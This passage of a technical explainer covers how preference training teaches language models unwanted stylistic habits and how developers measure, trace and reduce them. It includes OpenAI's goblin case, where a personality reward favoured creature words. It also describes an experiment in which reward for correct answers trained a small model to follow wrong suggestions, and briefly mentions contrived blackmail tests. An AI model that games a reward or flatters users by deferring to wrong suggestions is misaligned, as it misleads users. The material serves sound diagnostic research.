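| MultiPref | 2% | 73% | 0.01 |
| PRISM | 1% | 42% | 0.00 |

Humour had a strength of only 0.02 in Chatbot Arena, but when two responses differed in humour, the funnier one won more than two-thirds of the time. A long DPO run could therefore still teach the habit. Findeis and colleagues multiply by relevance because otherwise the trait that Chatbot Arena users favoured most would be offensiveness, which applied to only 70 of 10,000 comparisons. This is sensible for describing a whole dataset, but a developer concerned about a rare trait also needs the win rate.

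### Comparing responses or labelling them separately

Findeis and colleagues argue that it is easier to say which of two responses is friendlier than to give each a friendliness score that stays consistent across prompts. But a comparison doesn't show how often each model has the trait. Suppose only the trained model is sarcastic on 20 of 200 prompts, only the reference model on 4, and both on 10. Labelling each response separately gives sarcasm rates of 15% for the trained model and 7% for the reference model. If the judge answers "both" for the 10 shared prompts, strength is 0.08, which equals the difference between the two rates. Strength would also be 0.08 if the rates were 50% and 42%.

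The toolkit's instructions also discourage ties by telling the judge to answer "both" only if choosing one response is impossible. If the judge picks the more sarcastic response on each of the 10 shared prompts, strength could range from 0.03 to 0.13, depending on which model's responses it picks. Those choices add useful information if one model's sarcasm is much harsher than the other's, but are otherwise mostly noise.

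A judge that labels each response separately needs a threshold for what counts as sarcastic, and a slightly different prompt could shift that threshold. Separate labeling doesn't eliminate order bias either. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that six judges' scores depended on the order in which the prompt listed the scoring options, and recommends rotating the options. Separate labels are still the better main measure for sarcasm, because users care about how often they encounter it. Comparisons are more useful for traits that nearly every response has to some degree, such as formality.

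### A minimum report

A developer who publishes a claim about unwanted style should include at least five things:

- **The feature list**, as it stood before anyone saw the outputs, with the groups of near-synonyms, the judge's exact version and its full prompt.
- **The baseline**, from two samples of the reference model on the same prompts, beside the result for the trained model.
- **Intervals** for every share and every difference, from resampling by prompt, along with the number of prompts.
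- **Rates for each feature** in each model. If sarcastic responses rise from 3 in 200 to 23 in 200, the increase is 10 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 15.
- **A human-checked sample** from both models, with their names hidden. Two people should label it separately, and the report should give their agreement with each other as well as with the judge.

The sample has to include responses that the judge didn't flag. If people check 100 of those and find no sarcasm, up to about 3% of all unflagged responses could still be sarcastic, which is twice the reference model's measured rate in this example. With only 400 short responses in total, the two people might as well read them all.

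## Tracing a stylistic habit back to the training that taught it

Once a developer knows that a trained model is more sarcastic than its reference model, the next step is to find which part of the training caused it. This is harder for a released model than for an experimental one, because a released model has usually been through several rounds of training with different data and rewards. In April 2026 OpenAI published an account of one such search, for the cause of its ChatGPT models' habit of mentioning goblins.

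### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs of the habit to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

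Timing like this is weak evidence about the cause. A new model differs from the last one in many ways, and people might have started talking more about goblins because of a game or a film. But the timing narrows the search to things that changed around the launch.

The habit grew with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, when some users complained that "goblin" was appearing in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo. OpenAI looked again and found that the mentions were concentrated in responses to users who had selected ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. This setting gave the model extra instructions, including one to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

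OpenAI argues that a general trend on the internet would have spread more evenly. The uneven spread still doesn't prove that training caused the habit. A model that had never been rewarded for mentioning goblins might mention a few when told to be playful, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may be unusually fond of fantasy games.

OpenAI then examined the rewards it used in reinforcement learning. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

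That percentage counts datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores were. OpenAI also doesn't say how many datasets it audited. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with higher scores for the creatures in 16 of them. If goblins had no effect on the reward, a majority at least that large would occur about 1.3% of the time. If OpenAI had checked 20 such rewards, though, there would be roughly a 24% chance of at least one such result. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because the reward belonged to the personality where the goblins clustered. It was also meant to favour playful language, so it could easily have favoured goblins by mistake.

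The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without them. OpenAI tracked mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt during training, found that both rose by nearly the same proportion, and concluded that the habit had transferred. You would expect equal proportions if training had strengthened a general tendency to mention goblins and the Nerdy prompt then multiplied it. For example, the rate might triple from 2% to 6% with the prompt and from 0.03% to 0.09% without it. But some other cause that raised the rate everywhere would give the same pattern. The tracking supports transfer mainly because OpenAI had already found a reward that favoured the words.

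OpenAI also describes how a tic can pass from one stage of training to the next. If rewarded responses contain the tic, the model writes it more often, and developers may then use those responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

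OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and creature mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. However, withdrawing the prompt didn't remove what the models had learned. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. It had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words.

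The evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the goblin habit is strong but circumstantial. OpenAI doesn't report a training run that removed only this reward and kept everything else the same. Because OpenAI changed both the reward and the data, readers couldn't tell which change had worked even if a later model stopped mentioning goblins.

### What carries over to preference pairs

The goblin habit came from reinforcement learning with a reward for style, whereas DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. The equivalent of OpenAI's audit for such data is to take the pairs where only one response contains the suspect word and measure how often that response wins. If someone had used the Nerdy reward to label pairs, the response with "goblin" would probably have won most of the time, and a model could have learned the word from those pairs, much as Llama 2 picked up formatting from Gemma's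 responses.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses throughout training, so as goblins become more common, there are more of them to reward. If each of 100 updates raises the odds of a goblin by 5%, a rate of 0.1% grows to about 12%. Ordinary DPO lacks this feedback because nothing the model writes during the run gets back into the data. A loop can still form between runs if developers build the next set of pairs from the trained model's responses, and OpenAI names preference data as one place where reused outputs could reinforce a tic.

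The spread beyond the Nerdy prompt also suggests that pairs collected for one persona can affect the model's style elsewhere. A company might include some playful pairs for a children's tutor and expect the model to stay serious when it answers questions about tax. The DPO loss on the playful pairs depends only on what the model does with the tutor's prompts, so it doesn't stop the style from spreading to other prompts. Developers who suspect a group of pairs should therefore count how often the habit appears both on prompts like the ones in those pairs and on prompts unlike them.

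### "Rather than" in research papers

"Goblin" is a rare word, which made the habit easy to count and its source fairly easy to find. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied a more common phrase, "rather than". They compared 4,744 papers on natural language processing from 2019 with 1,821 from 2026. The phrase's average rate rose about sevenfold, from 0.134 to 0.993 per 1,000 words. The rate was even higher in papers that GPT models wrote from the titles and abstracts of real papers, although the prompts contained neither this phrase nor any similar construction.

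Two of the researchers marked which sampled uses annoyed them, without knowing which set of papers each came from. They marked almost none of the 2019 uses and about one in ten of the 2026 uses, though they seldom agreed on which ones. At the 2026 rate, a 7,000-word paper contains about seven uses. If each has a one-in-ten chance of annoying a reader, the chance that at least one does is $1-0.9^7$, or 52%. This rough calculation is consistent with the researchers' finding that about half of the 2026 papers contain a use that annoys a given annotator.

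Zamaraeva and colleagues found that raters in four preference datasets favoured responses with the construction. That result alone could reflect length, because longer responses have more room for the phrase and are often more likely to be chosen. The researchers largely removed this problem by also giving open reward models the same sentence with and without the construction, and the models tended to score the version with it higher.

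Instructing models to be honest also made them use the construction more. This matters for tracing the habit because developers often give instructions to the model that writes the responses. If raters then prefer the honest-sounding responses for their honesty, the construction will also predict the preference label.

To find which training stage introduces the habit, Zamaraeva and colleagues ran their paper-writing procedure on three versions of Tülu 3 8B, an open model. The first had only supervised fine-tuning, the second also had DPO, and the third had both plus reinforcement learning. This is much better than comparing two commercial releases, because the three versions share a recipe and differ only in how far training had gone. But even a sharp rise at the DPO stage wouldn't show which property of the preference pairs caused it.

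Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that a rater who sees one response gives it credit for stating what it doesn't claim, and never sees how tiresome this becomes over a whole paper. That is plausible, and it would apply to sarcasm as well, since one dry remark may amuse a rater who would be sick of it by the tenth. But the open datasets and reward models in the study aren't necessarily the ones that shaped the GPT models, so the study shows only that preference training of this kind could reward the habit, not that it did so in the models people use to write papers.

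### Measuring the pressure on a trait

Finding a reward or a set of labels that favours a habit doesn't show how much of the habit's increase it explains. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The team includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They want shared quantitative measurements to test the qualitative arguments that now dominate the subject, and they say they have verified the framework across reinforcement learning pipelines.

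Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, separately derive a formula for how a trait's average level changes in a training step. It turns out to be the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads through a population:

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Here $T$ is the average level of the trait, and $s$ is the score of a single response, such as 1 if it mentions a goblin and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $\omega$ is the response's probability after the training step divided by its probability before. The covariance and the average $\mathbb{E}$ are taken over responses from the model before the step. The covariance, called the selection term, is positive if training raises the probability of responses that have the trait relative to those that don't.

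Suppose 2% of responses mention goblins, and a training step makes those responses 1.5 times as probable on average. If each response's weight is its new probability divided by its old one, the weights must average 1 over the old distribution. The covariance between the weight and mentioning goblins is therefore 0.02 × 1.5 − 0.02 = 0.01, and the rate rises by that amount, from 2% to 3%.

The second term, called transmission, covers changes in the score of a response whose text stays the same. A response that mentions a goblin still mentions one after the model changes, so $\Delta s$ is zero for traits like this. The term matters when researchers measure a trait inside the network, for example by how strongly its activity matches a pattern they associate with sarcasm, because training can change how the network represents the same text.

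The formula doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it also applies to DPO. Taking the reference model as the starting point and the trained model as the end point gives

$$\omega = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \exp\!\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The weight is therefore another way of writing the implicit reward. A developer could sample responses from the reference model, label each one as sarcastic or not, and calculate the covariance between the labels and the weights. The weights over a whole training run can vary so much that a few responses dominate the result, so it is safer to calculate them between neighbouring checkpoints, as Soubki and colleagues do. This method can also miss rare traits. If the reference model is sarcastic once in 10,000 responses, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain no sarcasm, even if the preference pairs are full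 of it.

For traits with a fixed score, the equation is an identity, so it holds whatever caused the change, and calculating $\omega$ requires the updated model. Agreement between the formula and the measured rate therefore confirms that the samples and calculations are sound, but it doesn't identify the cause. Tracing the cause also requires connecting the weights to particular rewards or pairs.

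The equation shows that a trait can become more common without being rewarded directly, which is easy to miss. Soubki and colleagues trained a simple simulated model that chose among 16 responses to each of 512 prompts. The reward depended only on quality, but the trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. They call this effect hitchhiking.

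A model can become more sarcastic simply because training makes more of its answers correct, if its correct answers were already more likely to be sarcastic. Suppose half of a reference model's answers are correct, and that 10% of the correct answers and 2% of the incorrect ones are sarcastic. Its overall rate of sarcasm is 6%. If training makes 90% of its answers correct and changes nothing else, the overall rate rises to 9.2%. The rate among correct answers is still 10%, so a developer who separates the answers by correctness would have no reason to search the data for pairs that reward sarcasm. If that rate had risen too, the search would be worthwhile.

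### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks four kinds of evidence about the cause of a habit, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it adds | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The habit appeared after a particular training run or release | Narrows the search to what changed | Anything else that changed at the same time, including the users |
| It is concentrated in one condition | Points to the data or reward for that condition | The condition's instructions, or the people who choose it |
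| A reward or set of labels favours it | Supplies a mechanism | Another cause that contributed more |
| It disappears after retraining without the suspected cause | Shows that the cause mattered in that training run | Side effects of the removal, or variation between runs |

Several weaker kinds of evidence can be quite convincing together, as in the goblin case, where they all pointed to the same personality. Comparing checkpoints from before and after each training stage gives better-controlled evidence about timing, but this is still weaker evidence than retraining because each stage changes many things at once.

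A second experiment by Soubki and colleagues is an example of a controlled test. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. They trained one version without suggestions and five with prompts that included an answer another person had supposedly suggested. The suggestions were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version. They repeated this with three random seeds, using the same underlying problems in every condition for a given seed.

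They then tested the models on 512 problems with wrong suggestions. To measure how much the suggestions influenced a model, they compared how often it picked a particular wrong answer when the prompt suggested that answer with how often it picked the same answer when the prompt suggested a different wrong one. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. Agreement was not part of the reward, but agreeing was a good way to earn it. Because the researchers controlled how often the suggestions were right and kept the problems the same, the result is much better evidence of a cause than a correlation in an existing dataset would be, although the model was very small and the task was artificial.

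For a habit that may come from preference pairs, the equivalent test is to train again from the same reference model with the suspected difference removed. In the earlier invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, the chosen response was more sarcastic in 300 and less sarcastic in 200. If only the 300 were deleted, the chosen response would be the less sarcastic one in every remaining pair that differs in sarcasm, so DPO would probably train the model away from sarcasm. The sarcasm could then disappear even if the deleted pairs hadn't caused it. A better test is to delete all 500 pairs that differ in sarcasm, and to train another model with 500 random pairs deleted instead, to check whether shrinking the dataset has the same effect.

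Suppose 23 of 200 responses are sarcastic after training on the full dataset, 21 after the random deletion and 5 after the targeted one. If the pattern holds over several training runs, the pairs removed in the targeted deletion very probably taught most of the habit. Something else about those pairs could still be responsible. For example, most of them might come from one response source whose other habits encourage sarcasm.

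If the sarcasm remains after the deletion, the source of the data could still be the cause. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal update from a Google DeepMind team, Engels and Nanda (2026) report that filtering a trait out of supervised fine-tuning data often works surprisingly badly. They studied traits including confusion about the date and, in a contrived test, blackmail. For small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses removed both behaviours, but dropping the prompts did not. They attribute the two behaviours largely to unexpected transfer from the model that wrote the training responses, though they don't know exactly what in the data caused the transfer.

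Their experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to DPO. But it gives developers a good reason to try replacing suspected pairs as well as deleting them. They can keep the prompts, have another model write both responses to each one, label the new pairs in the same way, and train again. If deleting the pairs leaves the sarcasm in place and replacing them removes it, the source of the original responses is the most likely cause. The new pairs could also have trained the model away from sarcasm, so developers should first check that sarcastic responses don't usually lose in them.

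## Reducing unwanted style signals

A developer who finds that certain preference pairs teach sarcasm could delete them, but those pairs may also teach something useful. The developer could instead select better pairs from the same responses, rewrite responses, add new pairs, or change the training objective. Using more varied response sources or dropping a reward that favours the style can also help. Researchers have tested these remedies mostly on length, formatting, emojis and jargon, so we can only infer from those results how well they would work on sarcasm.

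### Selecting better pairs

If a dataset has several responses to each prompt, a developer can pair them differently without generating any new text. The usual method pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, which gives the largest reward margin, but the two may also differ in many other ways. Huang and Goyal instead choose the pair with the highest DCRM, which favours a large margin between similar responses. They call this best-of-N² pairing:

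1. Collect N responses to each prompt from one model, or N from each of two models. Huang and Goyal used five.
2. Score every response with the reward model, and calculate its log-probability under the reference model.
3. Calculate the DCRM of every possible pair. With five responses from each of two models, there are 25 pairs that combine the two sources.
4. Keep the pair with the highest DCRM, and train with DPO as usual.

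For Mistral's responses, with Llama 3.2 as the reference model, this cut the average edit distance from 526 tokens to 339 and the log-probability difference from 176 to 79. The average margin fell only from 0.0213 to 0.0178.

The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates after training on the largest-margin pairs and then on the highest-DCRM pairs from the same responses.

| Response source | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2B |
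|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own responses | 22.36 → 22.41 | 22.80 → 24.77 | 27.03 → 28.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.49 → 17.42 | 19.43 → 21.73 | 22.96 → 26.71 |
| Two sources | 16.20 → 16.82 | 21.72 → 24.53 | 24.41 → 26.14 |

The win rate rose in all nine comparisons, by 1.8 points on average. Huang and Goyal's main results show larger gains for two sources, but the baseline in those results had only one response from each model, which they acknowledge isn't strictly fair. Results on other benchmarks were less consistent. For example, when Llama 2 trained on its own responses, the new pairs lowered its Arena-Hard score from 16.67 to 16.07. Huang and Goyal suspect that Llama 2's responses are so alike that reselecting them makes little difference.

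Better scores don't necessarily mean less unwanted style. The next table shows how best-of-N² pairing changed the differences that GPT-4o-mini named between the trained and reference models' outputs. In this table, the two-source baseline is the original dataset with one response from each model.

| Model and response source | Desired share (%) | Irrelevant share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, own responses | 29.81 → 31.58 | 46.25 → 45.42 |
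| Llama 2, Mistral | 29.19 → 30.25 | 46.00 → 45.92 |
| Llama 2, two sources | 28.66 → 30.83 | 46.69 → 44.33 |
| Llama 3.2, own responses | 37.50 → 38.42 | 39.92 → 40.33 |
| Llama 3.2, Mistral | 35.58 → 34.25 | 39.00 → 40.67 |
| Llama 3.2, two sources | 34.17 → 36.75 | 39.67 → 39.67 |

The desired share rose in five settings and fell in one, from 35.58% to 34.25%. In that setting, the desired share of the training pairs rose from 37.83% to 40.25%, and the win rate also rose. By the earlier estimate of sampling error, none of these changes is distinguishable from chance on its own. The irrelevant share didn't fall consistently. Best-of-N² pairing seems to produce better training data, but there is little evidence that it makes a model pick up less style.

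Huang and Goyal also removed one part of DCRM at a time and retrained Llama 2 on its own responses. Without the reward margin, the method picks the two most similar responses, and the win rate dropped from 22.41 to 14.81, not far above the reference model's 12.57. Minimising the distance alone removes the useful differences along with the noisy ones. Removing the log-probability difference barely changed the win rate, which was 22.10. This makes possible a version that needs less compute, because many datasets already include reward scores and calculating the edit distance takes no model calls.

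DCRM doesn't measure which response is sarcastic. A developer who knows which style to remove could therefore apply it only to pairs whose responses a judge model rates as equally sarcastic. Huang and Goyal don't test this, and some prompts may have no suitable pair.

### Rewriting responses

If no two responses to a prompt are similar enough, a developer can create a closer pair by editing one. In contrastive revision, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues introduced in 2024, a strong model revises a weaker model's response. The revision is then labeled as chosen and the original as rejected. If the original is "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the revision only needs to replace "Sydney" with "Canberra". The two responses then match in tone and length, so the label can't reflect a difference in either.

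Huang and Goyal mention a similar method by Guo and colleagues from the same year, and object that both methods require a stronger model. Both also call that model for every pair. More recent methods, including the tie and counterfactual methods below, edit responses for a different purpose, changing the style while trying to keep the quality the same.

The main weakness of contrastive revision is that the strong model has edited every chosen response and none of the rejected ones. Its own stylistic habits can therefore enter only the chosen responses, as with fixed labels. Suppose it adds a dry aside to 5% of its revisions and never removes one. Only 5% of pairs differ in this respect, but the aside is always in the chosen response. In the log-linear model, increasing the weight on asides then always lowers the loss, so the weight keeps growing as long as training continues.

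Developers can check for this by running a style-only classifier on the original and revised responses. They could also have the strong model rewrite both responses, improving one and only rephrasing the other, so that both have its style. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses twice for this reason, but only to test reward models.

A revised weak answer may also be worse than one the strong model would write from scratch. That would be a drawback if, as Pan and colleagues argue, performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen response.

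### Adding ties

Developers can also keep the original pairs and add ties, such as the Canberra answer with and without the remark about maps. They randomly label one response in each tie as chosen, so over many ties the sarcastic version is chosen about half the time. Moya and colleagues proposed training on ties, and *Selective Tie Learning* derives the effect of a single tie on a log-linear model.

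Take the earlier dataset of 1,000 pairs, with a cross-moment of zero and $\beta$ at 0.1, where the fitted weights were 10 for correctness and 4 for sarcasm. The two Canberra responses are equally correct and differ by one unit of sarcasm. The sarcastic one therefore has the higher implicit reward, by a margin $m$ of 0.1 × 4, or 0.4. The effect on the sarcasm weight depends on the label:

- **Sarcastic response chosen.** The model already ranks the pair this way, so the factor $1-\sigma(z)$ is 0.40, and the update raises the weight in proportion to 0.40.
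- **Neutral response chosen.** The model ranks the pair the wrong way, so the factor is 0.60, and the update lowers the weight in proportion to 0.60.

On average the weight falls. If $d$ is the difference in irrelevant features between the two responses, the gradient averaged over both labels is

$$\nabla_{\theta_s}\ell = \frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)d, \qquad \nabla_{\theta_c}\ell = 0$$

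where $\theta_s$ holds the weights on irrelevant features and $\theta_c$ the weights on relevant ones. For the Canberra tie, the gradient for sarcasm is 0.05 × tanh(0.2), or about 0.01, and training moves the weight the other way. The gradient for correctness is zero because the responses don't differ in it. If the model disliked sarcasm instead, $m$ would be negative and the tie would raise the weight. Once the weight reaches zero, the two updates cancel. A tie therefore trains the model to be indifferent to a style, not to avoid it.

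Adding 500 of these ties to the 1,000 pairs would halve the fitted weight on sarcasm, from 4 to 2, and leave the weight on correctness at 10. Lowering the sarcasm weight to 1 would take 1,500 ties. Ties also help when the habit comes partly from leakage. With a cross-moment of −0.2, 500 ties would lower the sarcasm weight from about 8.9 to 4.2.

The simplest way to make a tie is to copy a chosen response and change only its style. If a language model does the rewriting, its own habits will enter the new version, but the tie doesn't reward them because that version wins only half the time. This is an advantage over contrastive revision. The greater danger is that rewriting changes the quality. If the model deletes a useful warning along with a joke, the tie also trains indifference to the warning.

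### Choosing which ties to add

Some ties affect training much more than others. If the trained model already gives both versions the same implicit reward, adding the tie has no effect. *Selective Tie Learning* proposes two ways to pick the most useful ties from a large pool. Both start by training a model on the original pairs alone and using it to score each tie. The developer then adds the highest-scoring ties to the original data and trains again from the reference model.

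The more exact method estimates each tie's influence. It measures the model's reliance on irrelevant features with a quantity called spurious energy:

$$E(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde\theta_s^\top \Delta\phi_s)^2\big]$$

This is the average squared contribution of irrelevant features to the implicit reward difference, before multiplying by $\beta$. The predicted reduction in energy from tie $j$ is proportional to

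$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m_j}{2}\right)\big\langle \nabla_s E,\; K_s^{-1}d_j\big\rangle$$

where $N$ is the number of original pairs. The tanh factor gives the strength of the tie's push on the weights. The term in angle brackets shows whether a push in that direction would reduce the overall reliance on style. It includes $K_s$, which measures how strongly the original pairs resist a change in the irrelevant weights once the relevant ones have readjusted.

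Influence can be negative, meaning that a tie would make the model rely on irrelevant features more. Ties between responses that differ in several styles at once can work against each other. Suppose a model favours both sarcasm and emojis, but sarcasm more. A tie between a sarcastic response and one full of emojis lowers the weight on sarcasm but raises the weight on emojis. For small additions, the influences of separate ties add up, so the best set of 500 is the 500 with the largest $A_j$.

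For a language model, calculating influence requires a gradient for every tie, an estimate of the curvature of the loss, and a separate set of held-out ties. The method that needs less computation uses only the absolute margin $|m_j|$, which a developer can calculate from the two responses' probabilities under the trained and reference models. It picks the ties where the trained model most strongly favours one response over the other. If the style differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as the original data, a tie's expected influence is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$. A tie with a margin of 2 then has about 19 times the expected influence of one with a margin of 0.4.

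### How well ties work on language models

The researchers tested both methods on Llama 3.2 1B, with 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. In the hotel task, they made ties by replacing seven irrelevant details of the better hotel, such as building age, with those of another hotel. In the emoji task described earlier, they made ties by deleting the emojis they had inserted into the safe response. The table shows how often the trained model assigned a higher implicit reward to the better response, both when the style no longer predicted the label and when it predicted the wrong label.

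| Ties added | Hotels: no correlation | Hotels: reversed | Emojis: no correlation | Emojis: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 30.5% | 71.1% | – |
| 500 chosen at random | 85.7% | 74.6% | 77.5% | 59.3% |
| 500 with the largest margins | 92.9% | 92.1% | 81.3% | 68.4% |
| All 2,000 | 95.8% | 95.3% | 84.0% | 75.5% |

Choosing ties by margin helped a great deal on hotels and moderately on emojis. The influence method, which needs more computation, performed about as well on hotels and slightly worse on emojis. Results were similar on the larger Qwen3 4B, though with only one training run per setting. Even with all 2,000 ties, Llama's accuracy on emojis was 8.5 points lower when the correlation was reversed than when there was none, so the model still relied on emojis to some extent.

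Removing a misleading clue can lower accuracy in cases where the clue still works. When emojis still pointed to the safe response, adding all 2,000 ties reduced accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6%. There was no such loss on hotels.

The test results also support retraining from the reference model. When the researchers continued training the emoji model with all 2,000 ties added, accuracy with no correlation rose from 71.1% to 81.7%. But the average squared margin on held-out ties, which should be near zero if emojis don't affect the ranking, also rose, from 20.7 to 24.7. Retraining from the reference model reduced it to 0.7. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have wrongly concluded that continued training had weakened the model's reliance on emojis.

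The emoji task is easier than removing sarcasm would be, because deleting the inserted emojis restores the original text exactly.

### Training against a style

Bharadwaj and colleagues train reward models against particular styles with a method they call counterfactual data augmentation. They take training pairs in which neither response has the unwanted feature and ask GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected response to include it. The original chosen response is still labeled as preferred. They then add examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the data from becoming too unusual, and fine-tune the reward model on the mixture.

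Counterfactual pairs differ from ties because the response with the unwanted feature always loses. Suppose a developer adds 500 counterfactual pairs instead of 500 ties to the invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, and the chosen response in each is more correct and less sarcastic. The fitted weight on sarcasm, which was 4 originally and 2 with the ties, becomes about −1.3. The model now avoids sarcasm, which the developer may not have wanted.

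Across the study's five features, the reward models' average disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection, since the reward models had favoured structure about as often as people did and sycophancy less often. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

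The method therefore suits features that a reward model overvalues, and a developer should measure whether the model overvalues a feature before generating the pairs. The study tests only reward models, so it doesn't show whether a chat model trained with their labels would write less jargon. Developers could use the same pairs directly in DPO training, but the study doesn't test this either.

### Changing the training objective

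A developer can also leave the pairs alone and change how the loss treats them. Early versions of this idea dealt with length. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods from 2024. One, from Dong and colleagues, subtracts a length penalty from the reward. The other, R-DPO from Park and colleagues, adds a length term to the DPO loss. Kim and colleagues added each method to iterative DPO, in which a model repeatedly writes new responses and trains on them. The average response was 1,709 characters without either method, 1,689 with the penalty and 1,613 with R-DPO. These reductions are small, though the paper promotes a rival method.

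Length is easy to put into a formula because a program can count it. For styles that are harder to count, Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, propose content-aware noise-resilient preference optimization, which learns the style from examples. For sarcasm, the steps would be:

1. Collect a small set of pairs in which many labels favour the sarcastic response.
2. Train the model on them with DPO, adding a special marker, or trigger, to each prompt. The model learns to favour sarcasm when the trigger is present.
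3. Train on the main dataset without the trigger, using a loss that accounts for what the triggered model would prefer.

With $t$ as the trigger, the loss for one style is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\gamma\,h_\theta(x) - \beta\,h_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) + \alpha\,\mathrm{SG}\big[h_\theta(x+t)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad h(x) = \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi(y^-\mid x)}$$

The constants $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\alpha$ control the strength of each term. SG stands for stop-gradient, which means the last term affects the size of the loss but training doesn't adjust the model through it.

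Suppose the first two terms cancel, $\alpha$ is 0.45, and the triggered model strongly prefers the chosen response, with $h_\theta(x+t) = 2$. The last term is then 0.9, and the factor that multiplies the gradient drops from 0.50 to 0.29. The pair has less effect on training because a preference for sarcasm would already explain its label. If the triggered model prefers the rejected response by the same amount, the factor rises to 0.71.

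In the log-linear model, if the triggered preferences stay fixed, this amounts to subtracting a multiple of the triggered model's weights from the weights that training would otherwise produce. The example pairs should therefore teach the triggered model as little as possible besides the style. If they also teach it to prefer correct answers, the subtraction will remove some of the weight on correctness too.

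Afzali and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B after adding biases to the data. When length determined 30% of the labels, the method's responses averaged 363 tokens, compared with 407 for DPO. GPT-4 preferred its responses to those of the supervised fine-tuned model 49% of the time, compared with 36% for DPO. Another method for noisy labels, rDPO, reached 57%, but its responses averaged 450 tokens, and GPT-4 may have favoured them for their length. GPT-4's comparisons covered only 150 prompts.

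The method also reduced harmful responses when the researchers reversed some safety labels, and it handled length and harmfulness together. They didn't test tone. A developer would need a separate set of examples for each unwanted style, and real labels are unlikely to match the examples as closely as they did in these experiments.

### Keeping a style from growing over several rounds

A small preference for one style can grow when a model trains repeatedly on its own responses. Kim and colleagues try to prevent this with preference feature preservation, a method that keeps the mix of preferred features close to the mix in the original human data.

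1. GPT-4o reads each pair in a set of 10,000 and infers which features explain the label. It picks one of five options in each of five categories: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness.
2. Small classifiers learn to predict these features from the prompt alone.
3. For each new batch of prompts, an algorithm adjusts the predictions so that the overall mix matches the original one.
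4. GPT-4o turns the features for each prompt into two differently worded system prompts, which are general instructions placed before the user's message. The model writes one response under each.
5. The model's own implicit reward decides which response is chosen, and training continues with DPO.

Kim and colleagues ran four rounds on a version of Mistral 7B. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 7.58% to 15.24%, compared with 13.13% for iterative DPO, and responses averaged 1,187 characters instead of 1,709. The mix of features stayed close to what it was after initial DPO training, whereas it drifted under iterative DPO.

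Preserving the mix of features isn't enough on its own. Much of the improvement depended on how the system prompts were set up. With only one prompt per question, the win rate was 10.79%, lower than for iterative DPO. With two prompts, but without gradually making them more alike from round to round, it was 12.30%.

The method also preserves any bias in the human labels. If the original raters favoured sarcastic answers in a third of conversations, the method's target would be the same proportion. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it can act only on features in its fixed list. It also relies on GPT-4o to infer the features and write the system prompts.

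### Choosing a remedy

The best choice depends on whether the developer can name the style, and on what the model should do with it.

| Situation | Remedy to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
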